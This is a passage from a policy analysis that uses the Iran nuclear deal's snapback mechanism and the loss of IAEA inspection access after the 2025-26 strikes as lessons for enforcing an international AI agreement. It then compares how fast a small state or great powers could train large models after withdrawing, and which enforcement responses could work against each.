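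The Iran nuclear deal's sanctions mechanism, known as snapback, was meant to prevent a friendly power from protecting Iran with a veto. If a participant told the Security Council that Iran had seriously broken the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution.

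The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020. Most Council members refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had left the deal two years earlier. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, shortly before the mechanism was due to expire. Russia and China argued that the three had broken their own commitments and skipped the deal's dispute procedure. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of fifteen votes, and a later proposal for a six-month delay also failed. The sanctions returned in late September, but Russia and China treated them as void.

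Snapback formally prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions on Iran, but it came more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits, and two major powers still refused to apply the sanctions. An AI agreement that copied snapback should name an independent body to decide whether it has been validly triggered, and specify whether a state that has left the agreement can trigger it.

By September 2025 military force had already replaced diplomacy. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties, and the United States joined nine days later. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran had declared that plant on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit it the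 next day (Weiss, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, 2026). The bombing prevented the visit. Inspectors have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper. The strikes therefore seem to have stopped work at the sites the attackers knew about.

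But they also deprived the inspectors of most of their knowledge. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. It now cannot locate the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or more than 8 tonnes of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The United States has offered $20 million for information. Iran says inspections cannot resume while it is under military threat, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

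A settlement looked possible in June 2026. Under a memorandum described in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), Iran would at least have diluted its enriched uranium, and the United States would have waived sanctions but not permanently ended them. The agreement soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz, and talks were still deadlocked on 1 December, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

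A strike on an AI programme could leave the same uncertainty. It might destroy every data centre on the register, but the attackers would not know how many chips or copies of models the state had moved beforehand.

### Three departures compared

The results of the detection and response test depend heavily on which state leaves. The table uses illustrative chip numbers and assumes that H100s run at half their top speed, as before, and that each state can use all its chips together.

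| Who leaves | Chips kept | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Response that could be fast enough for the larger run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small state | 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Cyberattack or military strike |
| A great power | 1 million | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Chip licences or custody agreed beforehand |
| Both great powers | 1 million each | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Licences or custody controlled by other states |

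Enforcement is most likely to succeed against a small state. If inspectors had registered its chips, other governments would know where to look. If those governments needed two weeks to confirm a large training run and two more to disable the site, they would stop a 10^26 FLOP run about three months before it finished, but they would miss the smaller run. If the state had dismantled its clusters and hidden only 1,000 chips, the 10^26 FLOP run would take 3.2 years, and sanctions might be enough. A small state with nuclear weapons would be much harder to coerce.

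The other parties could stop a great power in time only if they had prepared before it left. Its rivals would quickly detect its departure but would have little more than a day to respond. An export ban would not affect the chips it already had, and bombing its data centres could start a nuclear war. Licences that expired often enough might stop the chips in time if the locks on the chips worked. The United States designs most leading AI chips and China increasingly makes its own, so both are well placed to avoid or break the locks. The other great power would probably then resume its own training, which would end the agreement in practice.

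If the United States and China left the agreement together, the Executive Council in its original form would have no members. The two countries could keep renewing each other's licences unless other governments also held keys. The Netherlands could stop selling and servicing chip-making machines, South Korea could withhold memory chips and Taiwan could refuse to make processors, although all three depend on American protection or Chinese trade. These measures would slow the growth of both countries' computing capacity over several years, but each country could finish a 10^26 FLOP run with the chips it already had.
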